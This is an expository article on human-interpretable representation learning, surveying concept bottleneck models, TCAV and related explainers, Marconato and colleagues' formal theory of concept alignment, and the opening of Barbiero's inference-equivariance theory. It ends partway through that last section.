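# Human-interpretable representation learning: modelling the person who receives an explanation

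## Learned concepts and the people meant to understand them

Human-interpretable representation learning is the problem of building a machine learning model whose internal quantities a particular person can understand, so that an explanation in terms of those quantities means something to that person. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. Many methods in that field explain an output by highlighting parts of the input. For an image classifier, the result is usually a heat map (or saliency map), in which the brightest pixels are those that most influenced the output.

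*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a simple case where a heat map fails to explain a classifier's decision. The classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and the heat map highlights the car. Because the same pixels are also red and sporty, nobody can tell from the map whether the classifier responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", or predict its output for a red bus or a grey sports car. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports the same problem with bird photographs. Heat maps for different species mostly highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, whether the classifier relied on a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part.

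Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from such maps. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, and estimated how far each classifier relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without the word. Fifty online workers then looked at heat maps and rated how important the picture and the word had been. The maps conveyed which of the two was more important 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The task should have suited heat maps because the word and the object sat in different parts of the image, whereas concepts like "red" and "sporty" can't be separated by location. The experiment covered only two heat-map methods, but Elisha, Barkan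 and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, still start from the complaint that heat maps locate the influential region without identifying what in it mattered.

### Two ways of getting named concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numbers. These internal numbers are its representation of the input, and individual numbers may not correspond to anything people have a word for. A learned concept is a part of the representation, or something extracted from it, that developers present to people under a name such as "striped". Developers can build named concepts into a model before training it or look for them in a trained model.

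*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) took the first course, reviving an older idea with modern networks. In a concept bottleneck model, a function g takes the input x, say a knee x-ray, and computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space. A second function f computes the output from those scores alone, in this case a grade for the severity of the arthritis. The whole model is f(g(x)). Training it requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee x-rays for which radiologists had assessed ten clinical features.

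Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, and the grade is 0.4 times the bone-spur score plus 0.6 times the narrowing score. From one x-ray, g computes 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the grade is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The two terms explain the grade by showing that spurs contributed a little more than narrowing. If a radiologist notices that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image, she can replace the 2 with 0. The second step then runs again, and the grade falls to 0.6. This replacement is called a concept intervention. From the lower grade, she learns how the model's output depends on the spur score, but not what removing a real spur would do for a patient.

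In the x-ray experiment, where grades ran from 0 to 3, supplying the correct values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program looked up these values in the dataset, and no radiologist took part. Koh and colleagues say that careful human studies would be needed to show that doctors benefit from working with the model.

The benefit also depended on training. When Koh and colleagues gave the final grade too much weight relative to the concept labels, putting in the correct concept values made the error slightly worse, because the scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. More surprisingly, interventions helped less when they replaced the small neural network in the x-ray model's second step with a plain weighted sum, like the one in the example above. The weighted sum is easier for a person to follow, and accuracy before intervention was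 similar. They could not explain why interventions helped less.

The bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays, but less accurate at telling 200 bird species apart. The ordinary network had an error of 17.5% on the birds, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck whose two steps Koh and colleagues trained together and 24% when they trained the steps separately.

Post-hoc concept explainers are for people who already have a working model and may not want to retrain it. The best known is TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. To test whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras, a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the numbers at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of numbers. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped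 examples, represents "striped" inside the network. The user then calculates, for each zebra photograph, whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The concept's importance is the share of zebra photographs for which it would. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose result does not differ reliably from one half.

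In TCAV, the user chooses the concept and supplies the examples, sometimes as few as thirty. Newer explainers automate this work. In ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, a pipeline proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the images. ConEx then computes a direction for each concept by taking the network's average activation for regions that show it and subtracting the average for regions that show other concepts. The method scales to large datasets without manual labelling, but the people who will read the explanations have no say in which concepts it uses.

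Koh and colleagues found that post-hoc extraction recovered concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did. When they used linear classifiers of the kind TCAV uses to read the ten clinical features out of an ordinary x-ray network, the error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. For bird attributes, it was 9% against 3%. A network not trained on a concept may not have learned it in an extractable form. Even when extraction succeeds, it is unclear how to change the network's numbers to alter only that concept, which rules out the simple correction the radiologist made above.

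### Understandable to whom?

Both kinds of method give a person a list of names with numbers attached, and neither guarantees that the person knows what the names mean. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but is gibberish to a patient. Familiar words can do more harm, because an unfamiliar word at least prompts the reader to ask what it means. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that "matrix" means a table of data to an engineer and the surroundings of a cell to a biologist, and that "bias" is a systematic error of an estimator to a statistician but suggests discrimination to a regulator. These readers could find nothing odd in the same explanation and still come away with different beliefs about the model.

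Expertise changes people's concepts as well as their vocabulary. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, borrow from psychology the idea that people organise information into chunks, and that experience determines which chunks they have. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, so one concept covering both would be natural to her. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger, more detailed model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. They proposed this as a hypothesis and listed it among the factors that experiments should isolate.

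Researchers usually check a learned concept by comparing its scores with labels stored in a dataset, and they report the agreement as concept accuracy. This does not measure whether the concept matches what a person understands by its name. In the bird dataset used by Koh and colleagues, the original annotations were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had black wings in the data, every crow received the label "black wings". A model can therefore be marked correct for predicting black wings in a photograph where a person sees none. Marconato and colleagues point out more generally that annotations come from offline repositories, and that a concept with a familiar name may have a meaning incompatible with the one its reader gives that name. A concept can also have high accuracy despite leakage, which means that its score carries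 information beyond what its name describes.

The objection is weaker in some settings than in others. Radiologists assessed the clinical features in the x-ray data, use them to grade arthritis, and agree as a profession on what they are. Accuracy against these labels is therefore decent evidence that the concept means what a radiologist expects, but hardly any evidence that it means what her patient expects.

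Marconato and colleagues therefore include the person in the problem definition. They define human-interpretable representation learning as learning a mapping from inputs to representations that enables "a machine and a specific human stakeholder to communicate using those representations". The inputs x and representations z are lists of numbers, possibly of different lengths, and the mapping may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each z given x. In a bottleneck model, z is the set of concept scores from which the model computes its output. In the post-hoc case, z is whatever the explainer extracts, and the model's own representation can remain opaque. Because the definition refers to a specific stakeholder, nobody can certify a set of concepts as interpretable in general, as the same z may work for one person but not another. The definition leaves open what counts as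 successful communication, and specifying this is most of the difficulty.

### Meaning, faithfulness and use

Suppose a post-hoc explainer attributes a model's high grade for a knee mainly to "bone spurs". A radiologist can question this explanation in several ways. She can ask whether the quantity with that name changes with what she calls bone spurs in a way she could anticipate, which is a question of concept alignment. She can ask whether the model's grade really depended on that quantity, which is a question of faithfulness. Even if she accepts both points, she can ask whether the explanation is useful to her, for instance in catching a wrong grade.

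Marconato and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between the person's concepts and the extracted ones, and faithfulness as a relation between the extracted concepts and the model's internal representation. An explanation can therefore have one property without the other. An explainer might detect bone spurs just as a radiologist would, although the network's grade does not depend on them, in which case it is aligned but not faithful. It might instead report exactly how a quantity labelled "bone spurs" drives the grade, but the label would mislead if that quantity also responded to image contrast, and the explanation would be faithful but not aligned.

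Research on language models has an older, similar distinction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may not reflect the model. Where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Plausibility is weaker than alignment, because a regulator may find an explanation in terms of "bias" entirely convincing while misreading the word.

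Usefulness does not follow from the other two. Marconato and colleagues accept that a person may misread an explanation built from well-aligned concepts because they are inattentive, confused or given too much information at once. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a faithful explanation can be correct but too coarse to give any insight.

### Ways of testing whether people understand

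One test of understanding is whether a person can predict what the model will do. The idea goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), where "simulatability" is a property of the model itself: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective. Because human attention is limited, a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so no type of model is automatically interpretable. A large model can also take little work to run, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any one prediction follows a single short path.

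Experimenters have mostly needed a looser version of simulatability, which measures how well people predict a model's outputs on new inputs without requiring them to do the arithmetic. In the task Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the sports car example, a good explanation would let its reader predict what the classifier will do with the red bus. A related task also gives people the output and asks what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. Neither task isolates alignment, because someone might learn by trial and error that a high "bone spurs" score goes with a high grade, and predict well without understanding what the score responds to.

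Forward simulation has its place in a wider division of tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed and that remains the standard way to sort the evidence:

| Kind of test | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | the intended users, on the real task | doctors diagnosing patients with the model's help |
| Human-grounded | people, often without expertise, on a simplified task | forward simulation, or choosing the better of two explanations |
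| Functionally grounded | nobody | a computed measure that stands in for quality, such as how few terms an explanation has |

Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence that an explanation works, but they are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that these tests use a demanding baseline: how much an explanation from another human would have helped. Simplified tasks allow more participants and tighter control over factors such as time pressure, but may leave out what makes the real task hard. Computed measures are cheap, but they are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

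Work on concept models relies heavily on computed measures. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, names the three in common use: the accuracy of the final output, the accuracy of the concepts, and "intervenability", or whether the output improves as one fills in more correct concept values. Researchers can compute all three from a labelled dataset without human participants. Intervenability is the most informative here because it tests whether the model uses its concepts as the annotating experts would, although those experts are not the people who receive the explanation.

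Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, though estimates vary. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people. They did not count comparisons with human labels. The figure is probably too low, because their search would have missed studies whose title and abstract did not mention human participants, but they note that even a tenfold error would only bring it to 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31%. Existing user studies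 also vary in quality. Suh and colleagues came across many that asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, and many that recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors.

More experiments on real tasks would help but could not settle the matter alone. When Koh and colleagues had a lookup program correct the concept scores, the final grades improved a good deal. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people made the corrections. This made the concept scores significantly more accurate but hardly improved the final outputs, although the explanations made the models more interpretable and more trusted. The paper suggests that people and models were using different concepts to label the same examples. That is a reasonable guess, but the task result does not establish it, because the same pattern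 could appear if people made different mistakes from the program or if the model handled partial corrections badly.

Telling these apart requires a measure of whether the concepts matched. A computed measure has the opposite limitation, since it can show a mismatch without showing that it misled anyone. Each kind of evidence therefore has to be considered in turn and checked against the others. Formal theory comes first because measuring a match between a person's concept and a machine's requires a definition of a match.

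## A formal theory: the person as a second observer

Marconato and colleagues define a match between human and machine concepts by adding a second observer to a standard causal model of data. In the standard model, facts about the world cause an input, such as a photograph, and a machine turns the input into numbers. The second observer is a person who looks at the same photograph and describes it in their own concepts. Whether the person can understand the machine's concepts depends on how the machine's numbers and the person's description change together.

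### Two descriptions of one input

The generative factors, G, are the facts that cause the input. For a photograph of a car, they include the car's body shape and paint, the lighting and the camera angle. The machine computes its representation M from the photograph, and the person forms a set of judgements H, one for each relevant concept in their vocabulary. M and H have no direct connection, so any correspondence between them comes from their shared input. Only the concepts offered to the person, whether by a bottleneck or a post-hoc explainer, have to match H.

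Factors can be correlated without affecting each other. If manufacturers paint sports cars red more often than family cars, red paint and a low body will be correlated in photographs, but repainting a car does not change its body. Marconato and colleagues call factors disentangled if forcibly changing some of them leaves the others unchanged, whatever the correlations in the data. Such a change is an intervention on the world, unlike a concept intervention, in which someone overwrites the machine's score without changing the world.

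The vocabulary H can differ from G in more than one way. A colour-blind person may be unable to tell apart two wavelengths of light that helped to cause an image, so a real difference in G has no counterpart in H. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about, yet they can easily judge how red it is. Marconato and colleagues argue that redness does not cause the apple's appearance, and that people have the concept because it is useful to them. Much research on representation learning tries to recover G, in the hope that the true causes will also be interpretable. A model that recovered G perfectly for apples might describe them in biochemical quantities that most people could not interpret.

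The theory treats the concepts in H as understandable by definition to the person who holds them. It therefore needs to establish only whether the machine's concepts match ones the person already has, not what makes a concept understandable.

### Turning knobs to transfer names

Name transfer can be pictured as a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one thing they can name, and a display of the machine's numbers. The person turns the knob for size and watches the display. If one number changes, and they can follow how it changes, they can name that number "size". According to the theory, a person and a machine can communicate through concepts when names transfer in a way that keeps their meaning.

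Real users rarely have such knobs. If a model learned its concepts without labels, researchers approximate the procedure by running annotated inputs through the model and looking for numbers that match the annotations. If the model learned from labels, the labels provide the names, but a person should still be able to confirm them with the same test.

The definition of concept alignment states what would make the test succeed. Marconato and colleagues begin with the simple case in which the person directly understands some of the factors in G. For every concept Mⱼ that the machine offers to the person, there must be one such factor Gᵢ with

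Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ),

where μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is independent random noise. This equation rules out mixing: as long as Gᵢ stays fixed, forcibly changing any other factor must leave Mⱼ alone. Every factor the person understands must also have at least one machine concept that goes with it. It may have several, for instance if the machine records a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the person can trace both numbers back to the same thing.

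The definition also requires the function μⱼ to be monotonic in expectation. If the person turns the knob steadily up, the value of Mⱼ, averaged over the noise, must either keep rising or keep falling. The condition applies to the average because a learned concept may give slightly different scores to two objects of the same size. The same three researchers had proposed a version without noise in *GlanceNets* (2022).

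Monotonicity in expectation is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the definition sets no limit on the noise. A score that falls by 2 for each step in size satisfies it even if noise moves the score by 50 in either direction, which would hide the trend from anyone who turned the knob only a few times. Marconato and colleagues say, however, that particular applications can impose stricter conditions.

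The theory then replaces the factors in G with the person's own concepts in H and keeps the definition the same. Factors in G cause the photograph, but the person's judgements come after it, so "red" as the person sees it can't be changed directly. Someone has to change the world so that the apple looks redder, for example by letting it ripen or putting it under a red lamp. A machine concept might respond to the ripening but not to the lamp. The theory averages over the possible causes, so the match depends on how often each occurs in the data. A person who learned the machine's "red" from ripening apples could then misread it under the lamp.

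### Why disentanglement is not enough

Suppose that pictures of a simple object vary only in size and hue. Both take the values 1, 2 and 3, and hue runs from red to yellow. Three machines each encode a picture as two numbers, but in different ways. The table shows these numbers as someone changes the size and leaves hue at 2.

| Code | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3 − 2·size, hue³) | (1, 8) | (−1, 8) | (−3, 8) |
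| (size + hue, size − hue) | (3, −1) | (4, 0) | (5, 1) |
| (scrambled size, hue) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |

The code (3 − 2·size, hue³) is aligned. When size increases, only the first number changes, and it always falls, so the person can call it "size" once they see that it runs backwards. The second number rises unevenly as hue increases, through 1, 8 and 27.

The code (size + hue, size − hue) loses no information. Half the sum of the two numbers gives the size, and half their difference gives the hue, so another program could use this code as well as any other. But it is a poor code for the person. Both numbers change whether they turn the size knob or the hue knob, so neither number can accurately be called "size" or "hue".

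The scrambled code turns sizes 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 1 and 2. The person can tell that the number depends on size, because nothing else affects it. But the number drops by two when the object grows from 1 to 2, then rises by one when it grows from 2 to 3, so anyone who had seen the drop would wrongly expect another. With three sizes they could memorise the code, but they could not predict the number if a continuous range were scrambled this way.

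The scrambled code shows why a disentangled representation, in which each part responds to at most one factor, may not be aligned. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to their condition against mixing, using a measure from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018). For the number size + hue, fixing size at 2 and letting hue vary evenly gives an average of 4. Setting hue to 3, which moves that average as far as possible, gives 5, a gap of 1. The measure averages these worst-case gaps over all the values at which size could be fixed. Fixing hue and varying size also gives a gap of 1.

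A representation counts as disentangled if, for each of its numbers, fixing some factor reduces the gap to zero. The scrambled code meets this standard because hue has no effect on its first number. A number that never changes also meets it, but requiring monotonicity excludes both cases.

The equivalence also needs a small qualification, because this test of disentanglement checks that each machine number corresponds to a factor, but not that every factor is represented. A machine that recorded size twice and ignored hue would be disentangled, but it would not be aligned with a person who cares about hue. Alignment is therefore stricter than disentanglement about coverage as well as order. Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned concepts have no leakage, which is a stronger guarantee than disentanglement gives.

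### Concepts that come in groups

Monotonicity makes sense only for values that have an order. Shapes have none, and a machine will often represent "square", "circle" and "triangle" with three separate numbers, one set to 1 and the others to 0. Other concepts have an order but come in sets. A person may think of an object's position as a distance across and a distance up, while the machine stores its distance from the corner and an angle. If the object moves from 3 across and 4 up to 0 across and 4 up, only one of the person's values changes, but both of the machine's do, with the distance going from 5 to 4 and the angle from about 53 to 90 degrees. Under the definition so far, these concepts are not aligned, although someone who knows the machine's coordinate system would follow them easily.

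Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks of concepts. The machine may mix concepts within a block but not across blocks, so changing the object's position can alter both position numbers but must not alter its colour. Names then transfer block by block. Instead of monotonicity, the definition requires the translation within a block to be invertible on average, so that the person's values can be recovered from the machine's average response, and simulatable, so that the person can anticipate the result.

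Invertibility is a mathematical property, but simulatability depends on what the person knows and can work out. Marconato and colleagues suggest that people could follow a rotation and shift of position coordinates but might not follow a more elaborate invertible distortion of them. They also require the concepts in a block to be semantically compatible, and give "nose shape" and "sky colour" as an example of an incompatible pair.

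The code (size + hue, size − hue) shows how much depends on these requirements. Apart from a change of scale and sign, it is a rotation by 45 degrees. If the two quantities were horizontal and vertical distances, the code would describe the same position seen from a tilted angle, and it would count as easy to follow under the theory. With size and hue, the same arithmetic is baffling. The formula is identical in both cases, so only facts about people can decide which concepts may share a block. In the preprint of their paper, Marconato and colleagues called semantic compatibility "fundamentally a psychological issue" and said that user studies could assess whether a translation is simulatable, but they did not run any. Without such evidence, block-wise alignment risks becoming too permissive, since a single block containing every concept would admit any invertible code that someone was willing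 to call simulatable.

### Concepts that cause one another

So far, a person could change one concept without affecting the others, but many familiar concepts are linked. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would call a machine concept "temperature" only if changes in it went with changes in the concept for colour.

Block-wise alignment can handle this case because heating the metal changes its actual colour. The new colour appears in the photograph, so the machine's colour score changes along with its temperature score. Painting the metal changes only the colour score. If someone heats the metal but holds its colour fixed, each score follows its own factor. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that once someone has set a whole block of factors, changes to other factors no longer affect the matching block of machine concepts. They conclude that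 name transfer can still succeed, provided that not too many factors change at once.

The machine's internal structure starts to matter when someone changes its scores directly. Suppose the temperature and colour scores are both aligned with human concepts, but the machine has no internal link between them. A person who imagines heating cold, grey metal expects it to glow red. Translating that expectation into machine concepts gives a high temperature and a red colour. But if the person translates only the act of heating, by overwriting the temperature score, the colour score stays grey. The two results differ even though each concept is aligned.

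Marconato and colleagues call the machine's causal model an aligned causal abstraction of the person's if both routes agree for every possible intervention. Causal abstraction is an existing way of stating that one causal system faithfully summarizes another. Earlier versions required the two systems to be consistent, and the new definition also requires that a person be able to follow the translation between them.

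The difference matters in a standard concept bottleneck model, where replacing one score leaves the others unchanged. A user who corrects "temperature" will therefore see an output based on the new temperature and the old colour. If they expected the colour to change too, they will draw the wrong conclusion from the result, even though both concepts are named correctly.

### Measuring alignment

Measuring alignment in a real model requires machine scores and human labels for the same inputs. One option is linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). Researchers rescale the scores and labels to lie between 0 and 1, then fit a linear regression that predicts the labels from the scores and pushes unnecessary coefficients towards zero. The result is best when the predictions are accurate and each machine score helps to predict only one human concept. A perfect linear fit implies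 that the machine does not mix concepts and that each score changes monotonically with its concept.

Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately. For mixing, they suggest the interventional robustness score from *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the worst-case gap described above to the machine number's largest departure from its average in the data. For example, the number size + hue averages 4 and departs from that by at most 2, so a gap of 1 gives a score of 0.5.

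To measure monotonicity, they suggest a rank correlation, which checks whether pairs of factor values that lie further apart also produce machine responses that lie further apart. The table applies all three ideas to the codes above, with every combination of size and hue equally common. For the linear fit, it gives the share of the variation in a factor that a linear formula can account for.

| Machine concept | Linear fit | Interventional robustness | Rank correlation |
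|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 2·size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| hue³ | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| size + hue and size − hue | 1.00, but each number predicts both factors | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| scrambled size | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Interventional robustness and rank correlation should be used together. The scrambled code gets a perfect score on interventional robustness because that measure ignores order. The mixed code gets a perfect rank correlation because larger changes in size produce larger changes in the machine's numbers.

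The results for hue³ point to a different weakness, since this concept is aligned by definition yet gets an imperfect score on two of the three measures. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that linear DCI cannot account for nonlinear monotonic relationships. Their rank correlation has a milder form of the same problem because it compares distances, and the step from hue 1 to hue 2 moves the score by 7 while the equal step from 2 to 3 moves it by 19. Ranking the values themselves would give hue³ a perfect 1.00. A low score on either measure is therefore a reason to look more closely at a concept, but does not prove that it is misaligned.

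None of these measures is suitable for blocks of concepts or for concepts that cause one another, which are the cases closest to real use. Ten concepts with three values each also have 59,049 combinations to check, so in practice researchers have to estimate the scores from a sample. All the measures describe alignment with whoever supplied the labels, who may not be the person reading the explanation.

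A perfect score might not correspond to anything people notice, and Marconato and colleagues did not check whether it does. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested a different alignment score in a controlled study and found that it agreed with people's perception of whether concepts were aligned. However, that score compares the concepts of two models, so it doesn't measure whether either model matches a person. The paper also splits alignment into four properties and finds that one can hold without another. On data from real models, for example, two sets of concepts could have matching overall distributions and still disagree about individual inputs.

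### How many examples it takes to match names

Alignment should also make names easier to transfer. If a person has ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts and the machine's concepts are aligned with them, the person can switch one concept at a time and see which of the machine's numbers changes, so about ℓ interventions are enough. If the machine's code keeps all the information but is not aligned, Marconato and colleagues argue that matching the concepts may take up to 2^ℓ examples, one for each combination of answers. For twenty concepts, that is about 20 interventions compared with up to roughly a million examples.

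The larger figure is a worst case that applies when the code is arbitrary, so that the machine's responses to some combinations cannot be used to predict the rest. A misaligned code can be much more regular. For example, the code (size + hue, size − hue) is linear, and a program could work it out from three well-chosen examples without noise. The need for exponentially many examples comes from a lack of structure, of which misalignment is only one form. However, people may find a code hard to use even after a program has solved it.

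Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, worked out the cost when nobody can intervene and the only evidence is a set of labelled examples. Their method predicts each human concept from all the machine's variables at once, with a penalty that removes variables contributing little. It then pairs concepts with variables so that the total strength of the pairings is as large as possible and no variable is used twice. For the linear version, they prove that the pairing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labelled examples is at least

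64c²σ² · (p + √(8p·log(d/δ)) + 8·log(d/δ)) / E².

Here d is the number of concepts, σ measures the noise in the labels, p is the number of terms used to describe each relationship, E is the accuracy needed to tell the right variable from the others, and c is a constant that depends on how correlated the variables are. Because d appears only inside a logarithm, the required number of examples grows slowly as concepts are added. In the simplest case (p = 1) with a 5% chance of error, going from 10 concepts to 100 raises it by about 40%. But each example needs a label for every concept, so the number of individual judgements rises about fourteenfold.

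The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The machine's variables must be almost uncorrelated, with correlations below about 0.07 in the simplest case, although the method also worked in simulations with higher correlations. More importantly, the human concepts must be the true causal variables under other names and on other scales or, in an extended version, functions of separate groups of those variables. This second assumption removes most of the gap between H and G that the second observer was meant to represent, so the theory does not obviously cover the colour-blind viewer or the shopper with her red apple.

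Fokkema and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with ten causal variables, using the true values as labels. With a representation from one learning method, 20 labelled examples were enough to match essentially every variable correctly. With a representation from another learning method, the linear version mismatched 41% of the variables at 20 examples, 20% at 100 and 2% at 1,000. The data and the matching procedure were the same, so the difference came from how well each representation separated the variables. This supports the argument that a better-organised representation needs fewer labels.

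The same experiment shows that a correctly matched concept can still be a poor one. With 10,000 examples, the linear version correctly matched all the variables in the weaker representation, but the matched variables accounted for only about 28% of the variation in the true ones, compared with 77% in the better representation. A person could therefore name every machine concept correctly and still be unable to anticipate most of what it does.

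Labels, or some substitute for them, are hard to avoid entirely. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that several sound translations into concepts can be equally compatible with the data and the model, so some further mechanism has to select one.

### Whether understanding requires alignment

Alignment does not guarantee understanding, since an inattentive or overloaded person can misread even well-aligned concepts. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that how an explanation is presented matters about as much as its content, but they set such problems aside as questions of interface design. This is a reasonable limit on the theory's scope, but a highly aligned model could therefore do badly in an experiment with people without contradicting the theory.

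They also argue that alignment need not be perfect. An explanation uses only some of a machine's concepts, and only some of their values, so the concepts need to match only where the explanations use them. For example, a person reading explanations of why apples count as ripe needs "red" to mean what they expect, but may never encounter "blue". This argument is convincing as long as the inputs stay the same. If the model is later given pictures of plums, its explanations may start to use values that nobody checked.

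The other relaxation allows small differences in meaning, on the grounds that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. How much disagreement is tolerable would depend on the application. Marconato and colleagues cite *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) for the claim about people. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* supports only part of that claim, because it measured how much people's concepts differ and whether they realise it, but did not test whether they communicated successfully.

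Marti and colleagues gave each of 1,799 online participants one animal or American politician as a target and asked which of two others was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. When the same question came up again, they repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Two different people agreed only about half the time. Using a statistical model that grouped similar patterns of answers, the researchers estimated that the chance of two random people sharing a concept was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

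Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them. Marti and colleagues suggest that such unnoticed differences help to explain why people talk past each other in political and social debates. If people assume that others mean what they mean by "penguin", they may well assume the same of a machine's concept labelled "penguin", and never adjust the concept to check.

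The study also does not show that communication about penguins usually fails. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still point to the same bird, and their use of the word would change together from picture to picture. Their concepts could be aligned under the formal definition even though their similarity judgements differ.

*Avoiding Conflict* deals more directly with how speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts. It discusses the division of linguistic labour, in which speakers of the same language know different things about its words because their expertise differs. A patient, for example, can talk usefully about "arthritis" while relying on a doctor to know exactly what the word covers. Such cases support the view that perfect alignment is unnecessary. But the patient can ask the doctor what she means, while someone reading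 a concept score usually has no one to ask, so a difference that is harmless in conversation may matter more in an explanation.

The theory therefore makes predictions about people that its own paper does not test. Marconato and colleagues describe monotonicity as a cautious condition that guarantees a person could transfer names, but they created no new data and did not ask anyone to try. Their proofs establish how alignment relates to disentanglement and leakage, regardless of what people are like. Experiments are needed to determine whether monotonic concepts are easier to name than scrambled ones, and how much noise or mixing people can tolerate. The person in the model consists of a vocabulary and the ability to follow simple changes. Marconato and colleagues leave the limits of individual minds to cognitive science, so the model does not specify how many concepts a person can keep in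 mind or how much reasoning they can do with them.

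## A formal theory: the person as a bounded reasoner

Pietro Barbiero, a researcher at IBM, and his collaborators have developed a theory that does limit how the person can reason. In four papers published between February 2025 and June 2026, they call a model interpretable to a user if that user can work out what the model will do. The user has a vocabulary, as in the theory of Marconato and colleagues, but can reason only with certain kinds of rule.

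### Two routes to one answer

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with Donald Duck, who is too cold to sleep and has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions, set to 1, and a display that shows 3. He turns the wheel to 6, and later he is sweating and the display shows 1. He infers that a higher position gives more heat and reduces the number on the display, and he expects position 4 to be comfortable.

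Donald can now judge his comfort either by running the thermostat and translating its display into his own terms, or by translating the wheel position into an amount of heat and reasoning from that amount.

| Wheel position | Running the thermostat, then translating | Translating, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | display 3, so too cold | low heat, so too cold |
| 4 | display 2, so comfortable | medium heat, so comfortable |
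| 6 | display 1, so too hot | high heat, so too hot |

Barbiero and his collaborators call this agreement inference equivariance. If m is the machine, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation from the machine's terms into the user's, the condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

If position 8 switched the heating off, Donald would still expect a very hot room, and the equation would fail at that position. The thermostat would still be interpretable to him at the other positions, because interpretability is a matter of degree in this theory.

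The condition is a stricter version of forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, because it covers every possible input and not just a test sample. When an explanation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one, the condition also requires the simpler model to agree with the original, in addition to the user's reasoning agreeing with the simpler model.

### Why nobody can check every input

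Donald could test all eight wheel positions in a few days. But a machine with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible settings. A 10 × 10 image of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking a sample is feasible, but it does not guarantee that the user's reasoning will match the model on the inputs left out.

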